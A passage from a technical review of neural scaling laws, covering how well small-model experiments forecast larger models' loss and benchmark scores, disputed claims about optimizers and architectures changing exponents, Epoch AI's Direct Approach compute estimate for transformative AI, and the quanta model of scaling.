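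Including intermediate checkpoints in the fit also improved the forecasts, as long as those from the first 10 billion tokens of training were left out. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, leaving these out cut the error from more than 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. Choshen and colleagues treated the effect of the declining learning rate on the checkpoints as negligible, which may be reasonable for a forecast with an error of 4 percent but is riskier when choosing between two optimizers that differ by 1 or 2 percent.

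They also tried to reduce the number of training runs by borrowing the constants for model size, A and α, from another model family. With these fixed, checkpoints of a 1B OLMo model predicted the loss of the 7B model to within 1 percent. The same method failed for OPT, where a forecast from 8.7 to 175 billion parameters was off by 37 percent. Another option was to train the target model partway, but a reliable estimate took up to 30 percent of the full run.

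All five constants in the formula differed widely between families, but the fitted exponent and coefficient for model size rose and fell together, as did those for data. A higher coefficient can partly offset a higher exponent, so two laws with different exponents may describe nearly the same curve over the range of the experiments. A difference in fitted exponents is therefore weak evidence that two families' loss curves will cross, unless the gap between their measured losses also changes across several scales.

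### Translating a law from one dataset to another

A new dataset would normally need its own set of training runs. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a way to reuse an existing law. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, which ranged from web text with little or no code to pure code. They then paired models with equal numbers of parameters and training tokens, and found

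L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the losses of the two models, each on its own kind of text, and E₀ and E₁ are the floors for the two datasets. K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the reducible losses fall at the same rate and differ only by the factor K. Across all pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72, so the datasets differed more in their coefficients than in their exponents. Still, fixing κ at 1, which makes the relation between the two losses a straight line, gave substantially worse forecasts.

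The curves also predicted the losses of six larger models, each with 3.3 billion parameters and 20 times the compute of any model used to fit them. Using eight runs on a new dataset to translate an existing law could give much better predictions than fitting a new law to those eight runs alone.

Under this relation, L₁ always rises with L₀, so at a fixed compute budget, the model size that minimizes one also minimizes the other. A developer could then keep the same split between parameters and tokens when changing the training text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this roughly held for their six datasets but caution that it may not hold for other pairs.

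Some text is easier to predict than other text, so a lower training loss does not show that a dataset is better. To choose between datasets, a developer has to test the models trained on them on the same material. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a similar formula relates the test losses of models trained on different data, though the fit is noisier. Models trained on web text with little code improved less and less on code as their web-text loss fell. According to the fitted curves, even unlimited training on one dataset would leave the loss on another well above what training directly on that second dataset could reach.

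### Choosing a dataset by simple ranking

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (*DataDecide*, 2025) tested how often they could identify the better of two training datasets from small experiments. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. They counted a dataset as better if its 1-billion-parameter models had higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

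Ranking 25 datasets by the scores of 150M-parameter models correctly picked the better dataset at 1B parameters in about 80 percent of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each 150M run takes about 2 percent of the compute of a 1B run. The 80 percent figure counts all mistakes equally, although confusing two nearly equal datasets does little harm.

Magnusson and colleagues then tried eight ways of fitting curves across sizes. The standard version predicts the loss from compute, using a power law with a floor, and then the accuracy from the loss:

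accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

None of the eight made better decisions than simple ranking for the same compute. A ranking at one size cannot predict a crossing, and the trends for different datasets often appeared to cross. But true crossings were hard to separate from noise, and the success of ranking implies that few crossings changed the outcome. Fitting a curve also adds error, as in the example with two scales. When the true exponents are nearly equal, a developer can do better by assuming they are equal than by estimating them from a few noisy runs.

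In these experiments, compute grows only about 45-fold from 150 million to 1 billion parameters. Ranking would also pick the right design after a 45-fold increase in the worked example above, where the curves cross at a 370-fold increase. The largest *DataDecide* runs used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/30,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so ranking could still fail over the increases in compute that matter to the largest developers.

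Magnusson and colleagues ranked small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, as well as by accuracy. With the probability measure, decisions on two sets of programming problems went from little better than guessing to about 80 percent correct, but decisions on two sets of maths problems did not improve. For models close to the target size, accuracy was the better guide.

### Improvements that matter more at larger scale

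*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted its model of progress to published results and found that changes in the exponents contributed very little. It also estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues started from this estimate and tried to reproduce the gain by removing known improvements from a small Transformer one at a time. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual gains, including the change from an LSTM to a Transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together made training only 7.9 times more efficient because their benefits overlapped.

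They then trained models at several scales. A Transformer with four of its later improvements removed had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements mainly changed the coefficient. The LSTM had a shallower curve, so the Transformer's advantage over it grew as the target loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats.

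Replacing the 2020 rule for splitting compute with the Chinchilla rule also brings a gain that depends on scale, because the two rules diverge at larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues extended all their results to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 split | 352 |
| 2020 split to Chinchilla split | 3.7 |
| Improvements that work equally at all scales | 2.6 |
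| All together | 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88 percent of the total. The estimate in the first row extends the curves by roughly five orders of magnitude, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and would take about 10¹⁷ operations to train at 20 tokens per parameter. The estimate is also sensitive to tuning, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The growth of the gap within the measured range is better evidence than the figure of 352.

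The choice of baseline can also create apparent progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year because developers use more compute each year, even if nobody invents anything new. When the baseline is ordinary Transformers of the same period, the estimated gain is a constant factor of 2, so the growth rate is zero.

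*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown, which is too strong for a result that depends on extrapolation. It also suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up compute, and the historical data cannot rule this out. If so, research under a fixed budget might have produced a different mix of improvements.

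### A claim to have changed the exponent

Liu and Gore expect most architecture changes to leave the exponents unchanged. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports two exceptions. The first is model growth, which starts training with a shallower network and copies its middle layers partway through to make it deeper. The second is a small operation, placed between groups of layers, that rescales the signal and adds back the output of the first group. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain over a standard Transformer.

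| Design | At 10¹⁸ operations | At 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Added operation only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Added operation and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Added operation, more layers and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Using more layers without the added operation gave a constant gain of about 1.08. Making groups of layers share their parameters increased the compute needed by a roughly constant factor, so neither change affected the exponent.

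Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately. When they instead reused the standard Transformer's settings for the design with the added operation, its advantage in exponent disappeared. They also trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with about eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast. This supports the curve for model growth. The claimed gain of 1.8 at that budget is less certain, because it also depends on an extrapolated curve for the standard Transformer.

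By the C^−0.05 rule, gains of 1.12 and 1.25 correspond to losses only about 0.6 and 1.1 percent lower, so the evidence that the added operation changes the exponent is a half-percent shift in loss over two orders of magnitude. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the points lie close to the fitted lines, but tuning that suited one scale slightly better than another could produce a shift of that size. Another team would need to repeat the result with its own tuning.

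### Tuning can create or hide a trend

Tuning can greatly affect comparisons between optimizers. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Newer ones such as Muon and SOAP treat each matrix of parameters as a whole, and their developers have often claimed that these optimizers halve the compute needed for training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many such claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe let AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast.

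The best new optimizers trained models up to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues suspected that the speedup shrank because the larger models had unsuitable settings, and derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings to the size of the network. With these rules, the speedup stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, it quickly vanished, which could lead a developer to conclude that the optimizers have no advantage at larger scale.

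The second result makes it plausible that Muon mainly lowers the coefficient. It does not fully explain the first result, because the 1.1 figure comes from models trained on eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. Ramani and Jain (2026) found in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* that the optimizer can change the exponent, from 0.12 to 0.31 in one case. But they used a simplified regression model and left open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

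A gain of 1.4 lowers the loss by less than 2 percent, which is well within the typical error that Choshen and colleagues found. Developers can detect it only by comparing carefully matched runs that have finished. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate declines, so the optimizer with the lowest loss at an intermediate checkpoint may not have the lowest loss at the end.

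The test runs should also use about as many tokens per parameter as the planned model. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, Muon was best with smaller amounts of text, but SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times the compute-optimal amount. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that SOAP beat AdamW in runs of compute-optimal length or shorter and lost to it in longer ones. A test at 20 tokens per parameter could therefore lead a developer who plans a longer run to choose the wrong optimizer, even if the planned model is no larger than the one tested.

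## Forecasts of large models from smaller ones

The hardest test of a scaling law is to forecast the performance of a model much larger than any used to fit it, before that model has finished training. Developers have published such forecasts for models trained with up to 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller ones. Their forecasts of loss have generally been accurate, but forecasts of test scores, which matter more to most people, have been accurate only some of the time.

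### GPT-4's loss

Nobody can tune a run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error, so OpenAI developed training methods meant to behave predictably at every scale. As a check, the team trained smaller models by the same methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the fitted law is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began and used no partial results from it. The test text was the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the law predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy".

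If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, as Epoch AI estimates, the smaller runs took at most 2 × 10²¹. The re-estimated Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how hard that forecast was. Over this range, its best loss falls from 2.24 to 1.90 nats. Extending a straight line on logarithmic axes through its losses at 2 × 10¹⁹ and 2 × 10²¹ operations (2.78 and 2.24 nats) gives a forecast of 1.46 nats, which is 0.44 too low. A successful forecast over this distance is therefore good evidence for a floor on the loss as well as for a power law.

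The GPT-4 forecast is still a single case, and only OpenAI judged its accuracy. The company withheld GPT-4's size, compute and training data, citing competition and safety, and plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders therefore can't check the fitted law's constants or use it for another model.

### GPT-4's programming score

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The team found that, approximately,

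average of −ln(pass rate) = α / C^k

where α and k are fitted constants. If a small model's average is 2.3, for example, its typical pass rate is 10 percent. With k = 0.3, a thousand times as much compute cuts the average to 0.29, which corresponds to a pass rate of 75 percent.

The forecast used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The team registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

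The method needs measurable pass rates, so the team kept only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI hypothesizes that the same relation holds for the problems it left out, but this forecast could not test that. The average logarithm of the pass rates also doesn't determine the usual score, which is their ordinary average. For example, pass rates of 100 and 1 percent on two problems have an ordinary average of about 50 percent, but averaging their logarithms and converting back to a rate gives 10 percent. The team therefore had not predicted GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67 percent, which is an ordinary average over all the problems.

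On another task, Hindsight Neglect, extending the trend from earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse. The task asks whether a bet was a sensible decision when its outcome is misleading. It came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and accuracy had fallen with size across several earlier models. GPT-4 reversed the decline, similar to the U-shaped curves that Wu and Lo found for hard questions.

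### Llama 3's two-step forecast

OpenAI related compute directly to pass rates. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast that goes through an intermediate quantity, the loss on the correct answers to a test. (This task loss differs from the average loss on web text.) Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations, and picked out the compute-optimal model at each budget. It then made two fits:

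1. a straight-line relation between training compute and task loss
2. an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy

The line is used to predict task loss from the planned compute, and the curve is used to predict a score from that loss. Meta used this method to forecast its 405-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions. Meta extended the line from 10²² operations to 3.8 × 10²⁵ and reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final result. It plots the forecast and the outcome but gives no figure for the error.

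Splitting the forecast in this way makes it easier to see how errors arise. The extrapolated task loss may be wrong, and how much that matters depends on where the model lands on the S-shaped curve. Suppose the curve runs from 25 percent, the score for guessing, to 100 percent:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(5(L − L₀)))

An error of 0.1 nats in L changes the forecast by about 9 points in the middle of the curve, but by only about 2 points where accuracy is 95 percent. This made ARC Challenge scores easier to forecast, because after further training to follow instructions, the 405B and 70B models both scored near the top of the curve, at 96.9 and 94.8 percent.

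The S-shaped curve can also be wrong, particularly if no model in the fit has reached its steep part. Meta dealt with this by adding its older Llama 2 models to the fit, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. Those models had a different tokenizer and mix of training text, so Meta had to assume that a given task loss led to the same accuracy in both families. A developer without an earlier generation of large models would have to extend both the curve and the line beyond the data.

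Meta used the same small runs to choose the model's size. The best number of training tokens grew as C^0.53, and extrapolating this trend gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The published constants give about 10.5 trillion tokens, and rounding explains only part of the difference. An error of this size would have had little effect on the loss, since Meta found that the loss became even less sensitive to model size as the compute budget grew.

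### Good averages, poor forecasts of single tasks

The most favourable evidence on forecasting scores comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. To cover models trained past the compute-optimal point, they rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute and the number of tokens per parameter, M = D/N. Since C = 6ND,

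N = √(C / 6M) and D = √(CM / 6)

If the exponents for size and data are equal, substituting these gives

L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) / C^η

where η is half the common exponent. Changing M changes the coefficient and leaves the exponent alone, so the reducible losses for different values of M should form parallel lines on logarithmic axes. They did, for values of M from 20 to 640. At M = 5 the law became unreliable.

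Gadre and colleagues fitted this law to five small runs, which together took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. It predicted the losses of two models to within 0.7 percent, though each took more than 200 times as much compute as the five runs combined. One model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 640 tokens per parameter, and the other had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. This comparison excludes the 435 models the team first trained to choose the configurations. A single run at the top of that search's range takes more compute than all five runs in the fit.

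For test scores, the team fitted a curve from loss to the share of wrong answers:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

It then predicted the results of the 6.9B model. The table shows how far off each prediction was, relative to the model's actual error rate. For example, if a model gets 40 percent of the answers wrong, a relative error of 80 percent means the prediction was off by 32 percentage points.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
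|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The average score across tasks was highly predictable, but scores on most single tasks were not. The smallest errors for the average were probably partly luck, because when the team left one 1.4B model out of the fit for scores, the error on RedPajama rose from 0.05 to 10.6 percent. The team also selected the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored ten points above chance. This excluded tasks that small models can't do.

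A forecast of average loss is enough for a developer deciding whether a training run is worth its cost, but it is little help in predicting whether the next model will be able to do a particular task.

### Probability on the wrong answers

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for where the link between compute and multiple-choice scores breaks down. A model's answer counts as correct only if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong option. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which task loss ignores, so a larger model can have a lower loss and still score worse.

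| Model | Correct option | Wrong options | Loss on correct option (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 1.20 | right |
| Larger | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.92 | wrong |

The team tested five model families, including Pythia, on twelve sets of questions. For each question, they measured how closely the score followed training compute across the models in a family. When the score was the log-probability of the correct option among all possible continuations, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 on about 90 percent of ARC Challenge questions. They then divided the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options, as many tests do, and the correlation stayed above 0.75 on only about 40 percent of the questions. Marking the answers right or wrong reduced that share further.

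The raw probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute increased. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. The Brier score, which had removed a jump in LaMDA's results, did not solve this problem because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The variations also don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change whether the model's answer is marked correct.

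Meta's result shows that a curve from average task loss to accuracy can still work. It works if the large model divides its probability among the wrong options much as smaller models with a similar task loss would. A change in the training text could alter that division. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question, but they have not yet shown that such forecasts would be accurate enough.

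### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data. On 18 of them (39 percent), scores improved smoothly enough to fit a simple function of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend.

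The 39 percent figure applies only to these models and tasks. None of the models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the 28 tasks may have been too hard for all of them. Even if so, that doesn't help a forecaster, who has only the small models to work with.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text, the text used to measure loss, could reverse a comparison between training texts. They plotted scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, for models trained on C4 and on RedPajama. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on a collection of computer code. Only the losses differed between the plots, since the CoQA scores were the same. A curve from loss to score is therefore specific to a validation text, and researchers can't use it alone to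 decide which training text is better.

Differences in the experimental set-up mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre and colleagues' study and *DataDecide*, and found clearly different trends on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in Gadre and colleagues' data. This difference is less troubling because the *DataDecide* models covered a narrower range of losses, which makes a trend harder to see.

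### Forecasting one test from others

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models, but they can test models that others have released. Compute is a poor scale for comparing these models because some families gain much more ability from the same amount of compute than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replaced compute with a measure of general ability calculated from ordinary test scores.

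They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight tests and applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences. A single combination, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three accounted for about 97 percent. Within a family f, each of these ability measures S rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

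S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families. Ten times as much compute raised the main measure by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.17 in Pythia. The same S-shaped curve then relates the ability measures to the score on a harder task in all the families.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated from the mean squared errors that Ruan and colleagues report.

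| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the forecast from compute had to use one curve for model families with very different efficiency. But the team published its curves in May 2024, and when it checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B, they still predicted well. By plotting dozens of models, the team also found steep but continuous curves where earlier studies, with about five models, had seen jumps.

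The method also predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that take many steps, using a curve fitted to weaker models. On AgentBench, a collection of such tasks, the typical error for GPT-4 and Claude 2 was about 1.5 points. The team made the GPT-4 forecast from its scores on the ordinary tests, which they needed to place it on the curve. For a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict those scores from the family's compute line. Ruan and colleagues also note that the method does not account for test questions that have leaked into the training text.

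### From loss to imitating an expert

Some researchers have used loss laws to forecast AI progress as a whole. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to bound the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, assumes that a model is at least as competent as an expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. If a chess grandmaster needed 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program would have to play at about grandmaster level, because few games last that long.

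The argument connects the loss to the length of text that a judge would need. An ideal judge, who knows the probabilities of both the human writer and the model, starts with even odds and updates them after every token. If a human wrote the text, the log-odds move towards the right answer by an average of one Kullback–Leibler divergence per token. Barnett and Besiroglu take this gap to be the reducible loss. A judge who stops at 90 percent confidence needs an average of

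k = 0.8 × ln 9 / gap ≈ 1.76 / gap

tokens. Real judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply k by a slowdown factor.

At Gopher's compute budget, the re-estimated Chinchilla formula gives a gap of 0.16 nats. An ideal judge would need about 11 tokens, and a judge 53 times slower would need about 600. The gap falls with compute C as C^−0.178, so the number of tokens a judge needs, k, grows as C^0.178. Doubling k therefore takes about 50 times as much compute.

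Epoch AI's example of a transformative task was producing a convincing scientific paper, and it estimated the average paper's length at about 5,600 tokens. The table shows the compute needed for that length at three slowdown factors, approximately the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of Epoch AI's distribution. One column uses the original, unrounded Chinchilla constants, and the other uses the re-estimated ones.

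| Slowdown | Original constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10³³ |
| 53 | 1 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 290 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁵ |

Correcting the fit lowers the middle estimate about seventyfold, though both versions predict nearly the same loss for any model within the data. The slowdown affects the estimate far more. Epoch AI took its values for the slowdown from an internal poll and called it perhaps the most subjective parameter. The right-hand figure in the last row also looks wrong, because GPT-4 used about twice that much compute by Epoch AI's own estimate, yet could not write research papers that experts would mistake for human work.

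In 2023, Epoch AI combined this method with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast dates. It treated the method's compute estimates as soft upper bounds, because there may be ways to automate research that need less compute than imitating researchers. It therefore moved each estimate closer to 10²⁵, changing 10³² to 10³⁰, for example. With inputs updated in October 2023, the forecast gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029, compared with 2036 in an earlier version. Epoch AI said that this output was not its overall view of when such AI would arrive.

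### Objections to the Direct Approach

The bound depends on a very small gap between the loss and the entropy of text. For a 5,600-token paper and a slowdown of 53, the gap has to shrink to about 0.017 nats, but the standard error of the re-estimated floor, E, is 0.03. If the true entropy is 0.03 nats below the fitted floor, perhaps because E includes some shortcoming of the architecture, the real gap never gets below 0.03, and by the method's own reasoning no amount of compute would be enough. No run in the Chinchilla data came close to a gap this small. The constants are also for web text, and would be different for scientific papers.

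A constant slowdown is hard to defend as well. Suppose a model is perfect except that it gives a total probability of 0.001 to words no human would write at that point. This adds 0.001 nats to its loss, so a judge with a slowdown of 53 needs about 93,000 tokens, according to the formula. But the model would write one of those words about once every thousand tokens, and a reader might spot the first one. The formula misses this because the loss is an average over human text, while the judge reads text that the model wrote.

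The argument also needs a judge strong enough that convincing it is evidence of competence, but weak enough to keep the compute estimate low. A paper that merely looks right to a quick reader does not show that its author can do science, so Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time. Such a judge would miss much less, and as the slowdown approaches 1, the re-estimated constants give a requirement near 10³⁹ operations.

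The best Go programs win with moves that experts can easily tell from a human's. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that a system can be skilled without closely imitating people, which is why they present their method as an upper bound on the compute needed. That bound can be correct and still be too loose to be useful. If a model can learn a skill by practising and having its answers checked, the compute it needs may have little to do with how closely it imitates human text.

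### What forecasters need in 2026

As of 2026, developers rarely publish the loss of their largest models, so outsiders cannot test forecasts of it. Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to ability. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model, so ranking the two by compute would have put the weaker model first.

Part of the reason is that developers now get large gains after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after training on human feedback. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and of models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Scaling laws for pre-training loss don't include the effects of either method.

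Ruan and colleagues fitted scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with and without a prompt that leads the model to write out its steps. Their data show how this reasoning can change the curve. The table gives the fitted scores against ability, expressed as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to reach the same level.

| Equivalent compute | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
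| 10²³ | 7% | 19% |
| 10²⁴ | 18% | 64% |
| 10²⁵ | 40% | 93% |

Having a model write out its steps adds 12 points at 10²³ and 46 at 10²⁴, so a forecast based on direct answers would miss most of the later progress. Ruan and colleagues could predict the steeper curve from weaker models, but only because the prompting method already existed and they could test it. They studied simple prompts and left for later work the methods that use much more computation per answer.

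For reinforcement learning, researchers need yet another curve. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The share of problems solved cannot exceed 100 percent, so an S-shaped curve with a ceiling suits it better than a power law. The difficulty is that the early part of a run gives little information about the ceiling. Let x be the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in arbitrary units, and compare two possible curves:

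share solved = 0.6x / (x + 1)

share solved = 0.8x / (x + 1.33)

At x = 0.3 they give 14 and 15 percent, a difference that noise could easily hide, but at x = 10 they give 55 and 71 percent. A developer who stopped at the smaller budget could not tell which ceiling applied.

These curves also depend on pre-training, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it. A forecaster who knows the next model's pre-training loss exactly still has to estimate how much later training will improve the model, how long it will reason about each problem, and how those gains will carry over to the task being forecast.

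## Theories that try to derive the exponents

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their fitted exponents. Zhao (2026) still cautions, in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, that a scaling law may summarize behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

An explanation of a scaling law would derive both the power law and its exponent from facts that can be measured separately, such as statistics of the text. It would also have to predict the exponent for a new text or network before anyone measured it by training. Most attempts assume that the text itself contains power laws, which produce the one in the loss. Newer theories attribute the exponents to how networks are built and trained, and give the text a much smaller role.

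### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text takes a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Continuing a numerical sequence might be one. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first. The share of tokens that depend on the k-th most used quantum is assumed to follow a power law:

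p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

Suppose each token depends on one quantum, and the loss on it is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta still has the extra loss, b − a, on every token that needs a later one:

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is close to the integral of 1/k^(α+1) from n to infinity, which is proportional to n^−α. The loss above the floor a therefore falls as n^−α.

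If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for parameters is α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the exponent for data is different. A dataset of D tokens has about D × p_k examples of quantum k, so the number of quanta the network can learn, n, is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). With α = 0.4, learning twice as many quanta takes twice as many parameters but 2.6 times as much text.

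The model also explains how loss can fall smoothly while some abilities appear suddenly. The network learns each quantum all at once, but the average loss combines so many small drops that it looks smooth. Performance improves suddenly on a task that depends on one quantum and gradually on a task that depends on many quanta of different frequencies.

Michaud and his colleagues built an artificial problem with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one a small network had to report whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law above, with α = 0.4. With more parameters, data or training steps, the average loss fell roughly as predicted, while the network learned individual subtasks abruptly. So the mechanism can produce a scaling law if the data has the right structure.

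### Does text have this structure?

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on text using six Pythia language models. Their loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall with a slope of −1.083. Michaud and colleagues estimated those frequencies from 10,000 tokens that the smallest language model predicted well. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the language model used the same internal mechanism for them. When they ranked the groups by size, the slope was about −1.24.

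They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measured slope is compatible with the expected one. But a slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 corresponds to any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both the 2020 exponent and the Chinchilla one. The expected slope is also questionable because it relies on an exponent of 0.083 from a fit without a floor, while the quanta formula has one. Barkeshli and colleagues found that adding a floor nearly doubles the Pythia exponent, which would move the expected slope to about −1.16.

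The relation between the two exponents allows a sharper test, because α/(α+1) is always smaller than α.

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Data exponent the quanta model implies | Fitted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

In every row, the fitted data exponent is higher than the simplest version of the model predicts, and in the last row the gap is several times the standard error. That version therefore fails, though a modified one might not. Michaud and his colleagues note that larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data, but their model treats parameters and data as independent limits. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta model to motivate a joint law for parameters and distinct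 training tokens, but acknowledges that the separate derivations don't determine the joint law's form.

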